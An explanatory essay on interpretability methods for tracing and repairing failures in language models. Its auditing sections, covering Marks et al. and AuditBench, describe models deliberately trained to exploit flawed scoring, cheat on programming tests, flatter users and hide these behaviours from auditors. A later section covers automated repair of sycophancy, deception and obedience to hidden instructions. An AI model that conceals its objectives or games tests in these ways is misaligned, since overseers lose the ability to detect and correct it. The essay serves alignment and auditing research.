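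The choice of what to freeze during pruning can therefore create a mechanism that the original model doesn't use. If the chatbot's developers searched for a circuit that produces "mg", they might find one whether or not the chatbot uses it.

Another test shows how this could mislead them. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Rita urged …", the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first name. The two names in the pruning examples always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The complete model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs found a circuit that was nearly always wrong when the names had the same gender.

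Some nodes also had different roles in the pruned circuit than in the complete model. One distinguished questions from statements only in the circuit. Gao and colleagues' necessity test can show that the complete model needs a node, but not that the node does the same job there as in the circuit.

The replication froze nodes at zero instead of at their averages because this gave smaller circuits, though the researcher suspects averages would have been more faithful. The criticism also applies to the pruning, not to sparse training. One commenter suggested switching off many different random or deliberately difficult sets of nodes, so that a circuit can't depend on one convenient combination.

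Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing a task. They removed one non-zero weight at a time, collected the passages where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then tested the rule on new text by switching the weight on only where the rule applied, and again only where it didn't. If the rule is good, the first test recovers most of the weight's effect and the second recovers little.

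| Model | Non-zero weights with a rule that reliably held on new text |
|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 15% |
| Sparse, children's stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, children's stories | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia, 70 million parameters) | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but at least 85% of the remaining weights in the sparse models still have no reliable rule for when they matter. The rules also don't describe what a weight contributes to the computation.

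### Linking sparse models to dense ones

Because sparse models need so much compute, several groups have tried to use sparsity to explain dense models. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and linked their hidden states at every layer with small translators called bridges. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment, on when a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both results suggest that the two models represent some things similarly, but two examples are too few to tell how often.

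Other researchers start from a finished model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes the model's attention sparse. On two tasks, the important attention heads in the sparse version of GPT-2 had limited overlap with those in the original, though more than chance would predict. The researchers expected this because they wanted training to reorganise the computation. The sparse version may therefore give the same wrong dose as the original through a different computation, so its circuits explain failures reliably only if the company deploys the sparse version.

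Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, instead replace a dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ A × B

A new row of units sits between A and B, and each unit reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Developers can freeze these units one by one, as in a sparse transformer. The method needed less than 1% of the data that competing replacements used, and it reached the same sufficiency and necessity targets with fewer connections. Yan and colleagues applied it to Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, far more than any of the sparse transformers. But they replaced only one matrix in that model, so the rest of the path from question to answer stayed dense. They replaced every attention and feedforward matrix at once only in GPT-2 Small, and doing so required further training of the non-zero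 values.

Dense models may also be easier to trace than they look. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as sparse autoencoders, a popular tool applied after training that rewrites hidden states as a small number of active features. If this result holds widely, developers may not need to accept such a large loss of efficiency.

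### Models that add up the senses of words

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, leave most of the network dense and restrict how it can affect the output. Their model gives each token in its vocabulary 16 sense vectors, lists of numbers that don't depend on the surrounding text. The representation that predicts the next token is a weighted sum of the sense vectors of all the tokens so far:

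o = Σⱼ Σₗ αₗⱼ C(xⱼ)ₗ

C(xⱼ)ₗ is sense l of token xⱼ, and αₗⱼ is its non-negative weight, which an ordinary transformer computes. The logits are a linear function of o, so each sense vector always raises the logits of the same words, and the context affects only by how much.

The researchers noticed that sense 10 of many words for professions carries gender stereotypes. Suppose that after "My CEO said that", sense 10 of "CEO" favours "he" over "she" by 3 and has a weight of 0.5, while everything else favours "he" by 0.2. The logit for "he" is then 0.5 × 3 + 0.2 = 1.7 higher than the logit for "she", which makes "he" about 5.5 times as likely (e^1.7). Setting sense 10 to zero reduces the difference to 0.2, which makes "he" only about 1.2 times as likely.

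In tests with simple prompts, the more likely pronoun was on average 4.34 times as likely as the other. Removing sense 10 reduced this ratio to 2.88, and choosing how much of it to remove for each profession reduced it to 2.16, so sense 10 was a major cause of the bias but not the only one. A comparable edit to an ordinary transformer only reduced the ratio from 7.02 to 6.72.

They also edited the sense vectors of "MacBook" to associate it with HP instead of Apple. The model then wrote about HP laptops in reasonably fluent text. They show only samples of this text and don't measure how often the edit worked or what else it changed.

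The largest Backpack has 170 million parameters and predicts web text as well as an ordinary transformer with 124 million. It scored higher than the transformer on a test of long-range context but lower on a test of grammar (76.3% against 81.9%). Hewitt and colleagues don't know whether the design would work at much larger sizes.

The chatbot's developers could conveniently correct an association between a drug's name and milligrams by editing a sense vector. But models often split rare names into fragments, and the researchers say the senses of such fragments are hard to interpret. If the error lies in the weights α instead, the developers still have to debug an ordinary transformer.

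### Estimating the effect of every part

Developers can still measure how much removing a part of an ordinary model changes an output. For a model with 20,000 parts, testing each part would take 20,000 tests per output, and testing every pair would take about 200 million. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) presents COAR, a method that estimates how removing each part would affect a given prediction. Its developers used these estimates to edit models in five experiments, without further training.

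COAR doesn't require special training, so it avoids the drawbacks of a sparse model. But it gives developers a list of individual effects instead of a path through the model. They might learn that removing neuron 812 would lower the logit for "mg" by 2, but not what the neuron responds to or where its input comes from. The list can also miss neurons that do the same job, like the two leaflet collections with the same wrong dose, because removing only one of them may change little.

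### Where a fact is and where to change it

Researchers often check that they have found the right part of a model by editing it and seeing whether the behaviour changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) challenges this practice. It found that the place where a fact appears to be stored did not predict where an edit works best. It also points out that a successful edit doesn't show that developers had to edit that part, or that it was the best part to edit.

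For example, suppose a neuron in layer 5 of the chatbot wrongly links the thyroid drug to milligrams. The developers could change that neuron, or they could add 3 to the logit for "µg" in the last layer whenever the drug's name appears. Both edits correct the dose, although only the neuron caused the error. Changing the neuron might even be the worse choice if it also helps the chatbot recognise other drugs.

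Sparse designs avoid part of this problem. In a sparse last layer or a Backpack, developers know exactly how much each term adds to a score, so they don't have to infer it from an edit. The largest term still may not be the best one to change, as the wolf example showed. In a sparse transformer, a part with few connections has fewer ways to affect unrelated behaviour, which should make edits safer. To test this, someone could train a sparse transformer with a known fault, locate its circuit, and compare edits inside the circuit with edits of the same size outside it. Designs that route data to chosen parameters have an advantage here because developers decide in advance where to put the knowledge.

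### Failures too long for a circuit

The wrong dose suits this kind of analysis in one respect, because the chatbot chooses between two tokens, "mg" and "µg". But that choice depends on a memorised fact about one drug among thousands, whereas closing a quotation only requires copying from earlier in the text. The circuits described above handle simple choices, such as those involving quotation marks, brackets and pronouns, and most of Gao and colleagues' models read at most 256 tokens at a time.

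An agent, a model that works through a long task with tools such as a file browser, can fail in ways that don't fit this form. Suppose it misreads a list of files at step 12 and deletes the wrong one at step 80. A circuit for the deletion might show only that the model copied the file's name from its own earlier notes. The developers would then have to trace the error through the notes to step 12 and find another circuit there. Pruning also needs many similar examples with known right and wrong answers, but a particular failure in a long task may happen only once.

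Commenting on leogao's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a forum post announcing the paper, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could find the circuits behind a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons. Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model, with bridges to a dense one, on a narrow set of important behaviours such as deception or refusal. They expect circuits for complex behaviour to be so large that people will need other models to understand them, and acknowledge that some behaviour may have no simple description.

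## Do these designs help people find and fix failures?

Gao and colleagues predicted an error from a circuit, and Guide Labs explained why its model's test score fell, but both teams had built the models they were investigating. A design would be more useful if it also helped people who know the model less well. Researchers can test this by planting a fault in a model and asking someone else to find it.

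Suppose they want to know whether keeping each data source in its own part of the model makes the wrong thyroid dose easier to trace. They add 300 conversations with the wrong dose to one of ten sources. Then they train two chatbots on the same data, one with separate parts and one without, and give them to two groups of investigators who know neither the fault nor its source. The researchers measure:

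- how often each group names the right source
- how long this takes
- whether the chatbot gives the right dose after the group has repaired it
- what else the repair changed.

The ordinary chatbot shows whether people would have found the fault anyway. The small study of mlinspect lacked this comparison. Both groups need the same training records, or the experiment would partly measure the value of the records. Some of the chatbots should have no fault, since an investigator who always blames the hospital conversations will be right whenever they are the cause. The faults should also vary, because a design that exposes one easy fault may not expose others, however many people take part.

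### Clear models and unnoticed errors

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. They ran four experiments and registered their hypotheses before each one. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. Some participants saw these numbers, while others saw only the predicted price. Both groups saw the same predictions, so only the display could explain a difference between them. The researchers also compared a model with two features to one with eight.

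The researchers could exploit a weakness in both models, which added $350,000 to the predicted price for every bathroom, however few bedrooms the apartment had. One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, so its two extra bathrooms raised the predicted price by $700,000. A participant who noticed the odd layout should have estimated a price well below the model's prediction.

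| Experiment | Participants | Set-up | Effect of seeing the model's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Participants corrected the error less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Participants corrected the error less |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants first estimated every price without the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some participants got a warning about the unusual layout | Less correction without the warning, no significant difference with it |

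In the first two experiments, people who saw the two-feature model's numbers could guess its predictions more accurately. But they followed its ordinary predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its numbers followed that model's.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers distracted participants from the apartment itself. Another possible reason is that participants in the first two experiments had to guess the model's prediction before giving their own price. Those who understood the model would guess a price that was too high and might then stay close to it. The effect also appeared in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing, so this can't be the whole explanation.

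The participants were laypeople who judged one price at a time, and nobody asked them to trace the error to its cause or repair the model. The numbers may well help with that kind of work. The researchers themselves used the large number for bathrooms to work out which layouts would make the model fail. Similarly, a doctor who sees a list of active concepts next to every dose might overlook a dose that is a thousand times too high, but the same list could help a developer who is already looking for the fault.

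### Planted bugs and heat maps

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted several kinds of bug in image classifiers and tested whether post hoc explanations revealed them. The explanations were heat maps, which score each pixel by how much it contributed to a prediction. For one bug, the researchers placed every bird in the training data in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The resulting model could tell sky from bamboo 97% of the time in pictures with no animal, so it had learned the backgrounds.

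In a separate study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells models that recognise dog breeds. They saw pictures, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale.

| Planted bug | What the heat maps showed | What the participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Background gives away the answer | The background mattered | Were unsure, with median ratings of 2 to 3 |
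| Wrong labels in the training data | Much the same with right and wrong labels | Rejected the model because of its predictions |
| Some layers reset to random values | No change, for some methods | Rejected the model because of its predictions |
| Pictures unlike the training data | Often looked the same as for a suitable model | Rejected the model because of its predictions |

The heat maps' failure with wrong labels isn't very surprising. A heat map shows which part of the picture the model used, and a bird mislabelled "dog" is still in the same place.

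The participants could spot three of the four bugs without any explanation, because the model gave visibly wrong answers. They needed the heat maps most for the background bug. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted something unexpected, but some still recommended the model. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people know what dogs look like and might rely more on explanations in an unfamiliar task.

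### When nobody knows what to look for

In real debugging, people often don't know which bug they are looking for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on pictures of dogs, and added a signal (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to all the training pictures of one class.

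To check that a model had learned the signal, the researchers added it to pictures the model had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of the predictions switched to the class with the signal, the model counted as faulty. If fewer than 10% switched for every signal and class, the model counted as healthy.

Researchers tested heat maps and two other kinds of explanation. One, called TCAV, measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user chooses. The other uses influence functions to list the training examples that most influenced the prediction.

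The researchers then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed models from 1 to 5, as in the earlier study. They told only one of the two groups about possible misleading signals. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Healthy model, no hint | Faulty model, no hint | Healthy model, hint | Faulty model, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
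| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a hint, heat maps and TCAV made people slightly more doubtful about the faulty model, but no explanation led them to reject it. With a hint, only TCAV led them to reject it. The lists of training examples got the same median rating for healthy and faulty models. A more accurate attribution method such as MAGIC might produce better lists, but a person would still have to notice what the listed pictures had in common.

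Heat maps also raised false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues used pictures of dogs with a tag and measured how closely each heat map matched one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 as a perfect match. The simplest kind of heat map averaged 0.71 for the model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for the model that didn't, so anyone who trusted these maps would have blamed the tag in both models.

These methods are therefore better for testing a suspected cause than for finding an unsuspected one. If the chatbot's developers already suspect the units, they can test that idea, but otherwise they may never think to check. A ready-made list of concepts, like Steerling's, could help because nobody has to name the concept in advance. The right concept would still have to be on the list, and the developers would have to recognise it as a problem among thousands of harmless ones.

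### Searching for hidden behaviour in language models

In an auditing game, some researchers train a language model to behave badly in a particular way, and others try to discover what it does. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran one in March 2025. They had trained a model to exploit flaws in the way it was scored and to conceal this objective, and three of four teams discovered the objective. But four teams are too few to compare methods reliably, and people who know the answer can't play again.

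In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh every time. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, inventing citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on conversations that demonstrated it and others on invented documents that described it. They then trained each copy in one of two ways not to admit to the behaviour, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

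The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. In each investigation, it could chat with the model and use one additional tool. It then made ten predictions about the hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted the investigation as a success if any prediction was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
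| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of the first three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Pushing hidden states towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper is another language model that writes many different prompts, tries them all and gives the agent the results. Tools that examine the model's internals did less well. On the easiest group of models, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by almost four percentage points.

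How well a tool worked depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. For models trained on invented documents, continuing plain text with a helper succeeded more than 80% of the time, probably because the models could reproduce something like the documents. For models trained on conversations and then given the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. With a provenance record, an investigator would know which kind of training a model had, and so which tool to try first. The agent had no such record, and none of its tools could search the training data.

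The benchmark therefore doesn't test the designs directly. It also tests whether an agent can identify what a model does wrong, rather than which data or training step caused it. The scoring is lenient, since an agent can make nine false accusations and still succeed.

### Useful clues that nobody uses

A tool can reveal the right clue without helping the investigator. One planted behaviour was cheating on impossible programming problems by writing code that gives the expected answers only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder, a tool for looking inside the model, correctly pointed to the format of inputs and outputs in programming competitions. The agents still asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating.

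In other runs, the agents hardly used their tools. In two thirds of the runs where they could continue plain text without a helper, they never did. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of their own, and many pursued ideas from the summaries that were unrelated to the planted behaviour.

Clues did sometimes help the agent succeed. When it investigated a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, it succeeded in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat alone. With the sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to regulation, asked about them, and succeeded in 8 of 16. With a tool that wrote the start of the model's answers, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

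These results matter for designs that produce their own clues, such as source tags, concepts and circuits. Researchers usually test whether such a clue is accurate, but an accurate clue may not help an investigator find the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues used one fairly simple agent, so a more capable agent or an experienced developer might use the same clues better.

One post hoc method that Sheshadri and colleagues describe works only if someone has kept the model's checkpoint from before fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues (2025) used an agent to compare a model's hidden states before and after fine-tuning, and it identified the subject of the fine-tuning data much better than agents that could only ask the model questions. The method may work less well for failures that arise gradually from varied data, because narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces.

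### Fixing a failure without tracing it

Developers who can measure a failure may not need to find its cause, because they can try different kinds of further training until the measurement improves.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and following instructions hidden in a document. The agents read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes, looked at the scores and tried again. They could not use a stronger model's answers as training data and never saw the test questions.

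For each benchmark, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model resists flattery 60% of the time and training raises this to 70%, it has closed a quarter of the gap to 100% (0.1/0.4). The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve.

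The best methods also improved scores for all ten failures on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In longer conversations, rated from 1 to 10 with 10 the worst, deception fell from 7.5 to about 5.7 and obedience to hidden instructions from 8.7 to 2.1. These improvements are partial. For example, the best method for sycophancy closed 26.4% of the gap.

The agents did rely on a general diagnosis. Before training, each had to write down why the failure arises and why its method should help. In a write-up on sycophancy, one agent argued that earlier training rewards models for agreeing with users. This theory is about language models in general and doesn't identify the data or training step that made this model sycophantic. The methods that Chen and colleagues describe in detail didn't depend on tracing failures to specific data or training steps.

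In a proposal for reducing deception, a human researcher gave a more specific diagnosis. The researcher argued that the model knew the relevant facts, because it stated them correctly when asked neutrally and contradicted them only under pressure. The researcher proposed training the model to answer under pressure as it would without it. The agents' best method against deception used the same basic idea. Both methods depend on knowing when the model fails, but neither requires knowing which training data caused the failures.

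A similar search worked for a much larger model. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 took about 60 hours to produce roughly 2,400 training examples for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. If developers can improve a model this quickly, spending weeks tracing each failure may seem hard to justify.

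### What a repair can miss

Developers who don't know a failure's cause have to judge a repair entirely by tests, so their choice of tests matters. When Chen and colleagues' agents used a single benchmark to work on obedience to hidden instructions, they closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. The same method closed 2% of the gap on one related benchmark and widened the gap by 11.9% on another.

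Some methods improved a score by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. In one experiment on harmful requests, the share of harmless requests the model answered fell as low as 6%. The researchers rejected such methods using a separate check, but they had to anticipate the problem to include it.

The check for other side effects was less sensitive. For all ten failures, the best methods lowered the score on an instruction-following test, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. They all passed the check because it had so few test questions that it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

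Tracing can help developers decide what else to test. Suppose a filter has again deleted every reference answer in micrograms, and the chatbot's developers notice only that it gives the wrong dose for the thyroid drug. After they fine-tune it on correct answers about that drug, it passes every test they have written, but it may still give the wrong dose for other drugs normally measured in micrograms. If they had traced the failure to the filter, they could have looked up the other deleted answers and tested the chatbot on those drugs too.

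Training can hide a problem without fixing it. Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately trained their models not to admit to their planted behaviours, and the models admitted to them much less often but still displayed them. A developer whose only test was to ask the model about its behaviour could produce the same result by accident, and would conclude that the training had solved the problem.

### Whether untraced failures return

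If developers leave the cause in place, the failure may return when they train the next model. The filter would delete the same answers again, and the new chatbot would need the same repair.

The goblins that carried over into GPT-5.5 are some evidence that an untraced failure can pass from one model to the next through shared data, but they don't show how often a failure returns after developers have trained it away.

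Later training could also undo a repair. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

If failures return in new models, developers can either repeat the repair each time or trace the cause. Which takes less work depends on the cause, which developers don't know until they have at least begun to trace it. Repeating the repair may be less work when it takes a few days and the cause is spread over millions of documents. But a faulty filter takes minutes to correct once someone has found it, and no later model then needs the repair.

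Repairing a model without tracing the failure also requires someone to have noticed the failure and built a test for it. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures among the main limits of their approach, because the agents can't make improvements without a benchmark. Tracing also requires an observed failure, but one bad answer can be enough to start.

### The missing comparison

The table compares the studies with the test of the two chatbots described at the start. It includes the mlinspect study by Grafberger, Groth and colleagues, which comes closest to having people trace a planted fault with a tool built for that purpose.

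| Study | Planted or known fault | Comparison | What investigators had to find | Repair tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Yes | Same model with its numbers hidden | A wrong prediction | No |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2020 | Yes | Healthy model | Whether the model was fit for sale | No |
| Adebayo and colleagues, 2022 | Yes | Healthy model, and no explanation | Whether the model was fit for use | No |
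| Grafberger, Groth and colleagues | Yes | None | The faulty step in a data pipeline | No |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Yes | Same model with different tools | The hidden behaviour | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Known failure, unknown cause | Model before the repair | Nothing, since the agents knew the failure | Yes, with side effects |

None of these studies compares how well people trace the same fault in a model built for tracing and in a matched ordinary one. Wong and colleagues found that people predicted a classifier's choices better when its last layer was sparse rather than dense. But the apartment experiments show that people can predict a model better and still be worse at noticing its errors.

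Researchers could now compare these designs with existing methods, which has not yet been done. Sheshadri and colleagues' 56 models, 13 sets of tools and 16 repetitions amount to 11,648 investigations, far more than human teams could complete. For the comparison, researchers could plant similar behaviours in one of ten data sources, train a model with removable parts and an ordinary model on the same data, and ask agents to name the source and repair each model.

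The size of the models would affect the result. With a small model, investigators can leave out each source in turn and fine-tune ten times, perhaps in an afternoon, so removable parts would save them little time. With a large model, each run might take days, so switching off a source in minutes would help much more. A comparison on small models alone could therefore underestimate how useful such a design is to the companies that train the largest ones.
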